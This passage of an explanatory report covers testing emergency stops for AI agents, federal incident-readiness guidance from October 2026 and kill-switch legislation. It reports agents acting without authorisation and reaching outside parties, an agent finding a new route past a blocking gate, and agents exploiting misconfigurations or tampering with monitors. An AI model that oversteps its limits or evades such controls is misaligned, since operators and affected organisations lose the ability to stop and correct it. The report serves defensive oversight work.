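| Shut down the monitor | The agents pause, and someone receives an alert |
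| Delay the logs by ten minutes | The engineer can see that the logs are late |

Stopping agents during an overload is worth practising because overload is the condition a runaway agent is most likely to cause. Staff can create one by having the database reject the agents' requests, so that all the agents retry at once. They should measure how long the stop order takes to arrive at each load, and can raise the load until the order takes longer than its time limit. The company then knows how much traffic its stop can withstand and can cap the agents' traffic below that level.

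Partial outages are harder to handle than complete ones. If the stop reaches none of the agents, the engineer sees at once that something is wrong, but if it reaches 15 of the 20, most activity stops and she may conclude that it worked. Faults can also occur together. The six in the table make 15 pairs, and it makes sense to begin with those that share a cause. For example, if the login system and the agents use the same database, overload could slow both.

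Fault injection can also measure how well a proof test detects faults. If one team plants 20 different faults in a copy of the stop and the regular test finds 16, the test finds about 80 percent of that kind of fault. This gives a rough value for *c* in the earlier formula, although the team can plant only the faults it thinks of.

Staff should first run these tests on a copy of the system, because a safety control can itself cause harm. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026) reports that in 2023, account lockouts on building-control devices denied operators access during emergencies. A copy may lack the connections that cause trouble in the live system, so after the copy passes, a company can repeat the test on one or two live agents whose work it can easily undo.

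People also need practice working without the agents. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026) argues that a control room that relies on AI should sometimes operate with part of it switched off. Operators would then learn which decisions become slower, which need extra approval and which work has to wait. The article distinguishes a human override from a fallback, because staff may have the power to switch the AI off but no longer know how to do its job. An engineer also has less reason to hesitate before stopping an agent if she knows that her colleagues can manage without it for a day.

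A company may lose its agents without choosing to. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, the US government used an export-control order in 2026 to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and customers without a fallback had to find one immediately.

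### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The voluntary guidance is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Its ten practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

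The guidance defines a control incident as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. Recording near-misses would help companies estimate how often stops fail, because each near-miss that leads to a stop order tests the stop under real conditions.

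For the preparation stage, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that assigns a response to each kind of incident, software that enforces the policy automatically, and mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly. They advise developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before using them. Drills should cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. The recommendation on drills sets no frequency and the one on termination sets no time limit, so two companies could both follow the guidance and have very different emergency stops.

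**Shutdown triggers.** According to The Vanguard USA, the guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. Stopping agents when a monitor fails is a fail-closed rule, so the agents lose running time whenever the monitor is down. If the monitor is down 0.5 percent of the time, they lose about 44 hours a year.

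The National Law Review adds that developers should shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. OpenAI did this in stages in July 2026.

**Evidence.** Under the guidance, developers should keep whatever they need to investigate an incident, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its checkpoints, the test environment and the network logs. They should also keep the actions that the controls rejected. These are easy to overlook because they did no harm, but they show what the agent tried to do after the stop. The logs should be timestamped and hard to tamper with. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them. The National Law Review warns that keeping so much may conflict with a company's privacy rules, and advises settling this before an incident.

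**Restart.** Before agents resume, developers should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. This is in effect a proof test run just after an incident, when the controls are most likely to be damaged. Developers should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May found incidents hard to reproduce, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. Developers can avoid this problem by replaying the recorded tool calls to the gate instead of running the model again. This test shows whether the gate now blocks the old route, but the agent may find a new one, as OpenAI's agent did after its server restart in July.

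The workshop participants also discussed tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined agent failure. These can reveal that nobody knows who may order a stop, but a live drill is still needed to find an expired certificate or a tool that bypasses the gate.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that federal guidance recommends executives be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, once they know the risks. This could slow a stop if staff take it to mean they need an executive's consent. Reserving only the restart for senior staff would be safer, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a premature restart.

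The guidance also cautions against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that AI companies do almost exactly this because people cannot read so much data. A monitor and an agent built on the same model may share a fault. A spending limit or deletion count is cruder than a model but fails for different reasons.

NIST regards the guidance as a starting point. It plans to revise its general incident-response advice and to write more about autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

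### Whether the guidance helps those outside

Mitiga's chief operating officer objects in TechRadar that the guidance serves agent developers more than the organisations their agents harm. He counts roughly 30 disclosed cases between July and October 2026 in which agents from four companies acted without authorisation during training or tests. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He estimates the true total at over 80 but does not explain in detail how he reached that figure.

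He objects that the definition of a control incident leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. He also objects that the layers developers should monitor do not include the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts in a customer's systems. His third complaint is that developers are to revoke only the credentials they control, so an outside organisation has to find and cancel any others itself.

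The second complaint matters most for stopping an agent. Suppose an AI company's agent has created an access token in a hospital's booking system. The company can end the run and truthfully report that the agent has stopped, but the token still works for anyone who has it. Only the hospital can cancel the token, and only if it knows the token exists.

The criticism goes too far if it implies that outsiders gain nothing from the guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set up channels for reports from affected third parties, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with those parties. Outsiders also benefit whenever a developer stops an agent before it reaches them. The guidance treats prompt injection as an attack by someone else, which ordinary security guidance covers, without denying that it is dangerous. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells incident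 response to the kind of organisation that the guidance neglects, according to the article, but the gap around tokens is still real.

### What the law requires

Some of the measures below call for a stop to exist, while others call for someone to show that it works. Only two are binding law.

| Measure | Status | Must a stop exist? | Must someone show that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, but not yet in application | Yes, for high-risk systems | Before sale, usually by the provider itself |
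| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Yes, for the most advanced systems | No test in published summaries |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Senate fast track blocked; House bill introduced | Yes | No test in published summaries |
| California's executive order | Experts are preparing advice | To be recommended | Yes, by continuing independent checks |
| SEC market access rule (US) | In force | Yes, as limits that block orders | Yearly review and certification |

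Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. They must, for example, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness, so the requirement covers an agent that decides who receives a loan. It probably doesn't cover one that closes dormant accounts.

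Other articles require the provider to test the system before selling it, and the business that uses it to assign oversight to trained people with the necessary authority. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Article 14 does not require regular drills, so a stop could pass its test before sale and break a month later. In July 2026, an amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

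An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that EU law relies on continuous testing and monitoring and does not mention a red button. This is true of Article 55, which requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage their models' risks in general. But the argument overlooks Article 14, which requires the provider of a high-risk system built on such a model to include a stop.

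**The US bills.** According to SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to halt their systems and make them report any loss of control to the Department of Homeland Security, which could impose penalties of up to $20 million a day. The first duty arguably implies that the shutdown mechanism has to work. But if nobody has to test it, a regulator might discover that it doesn't work only after an incident.

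ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September 2026, and that Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House on 24 September. ITPro expected it could be months before the president signed any such bill. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents, which could in time include standards for testing emergency stops.

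These bills deal mainly with technology, but the lack of a usable stop may more often be a legal problem. Financial Express reports that in Perez's incident study, the missing element was legal in four out of five cases that lacked a usable stop. Britain's government rejected a kill-switch amendment to a cybersecurity bill, arguing that the country cannot simply turn AI off.

California Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 comes closest to requiring evidence. It calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced models, and for ongoing independent verification that the mechanisms work. The order does not yet impose a duty on companies.

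**The SEC's market access rule**, adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule requires more ongoing evidence than Article 14 because it applies for as long as the broker trades.

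But a review and a signature don't show that a control works. The rule was in force when Knight Capital's router ran out of control in 2012, and the SEC later found that Knight's certification for that year was defective. A drill that sent one oversized order to a test exchange would have shown that Knight's limit was not connected to its router.

Experience with other security rules also suggests that statements of compliance are weak evidence. Help Net Security cites a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of US defence contractors claimed to meet a federal security standard, but only 30 percent had passed a verified assessment, though some of the others may not have taken one yet. It also describes a George Mason University study of 292 policy documents on critical infrastructure, which found eight recovery obligations for systems that control physical processes. Seven of them only required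 the operator to notify the government of a failure.
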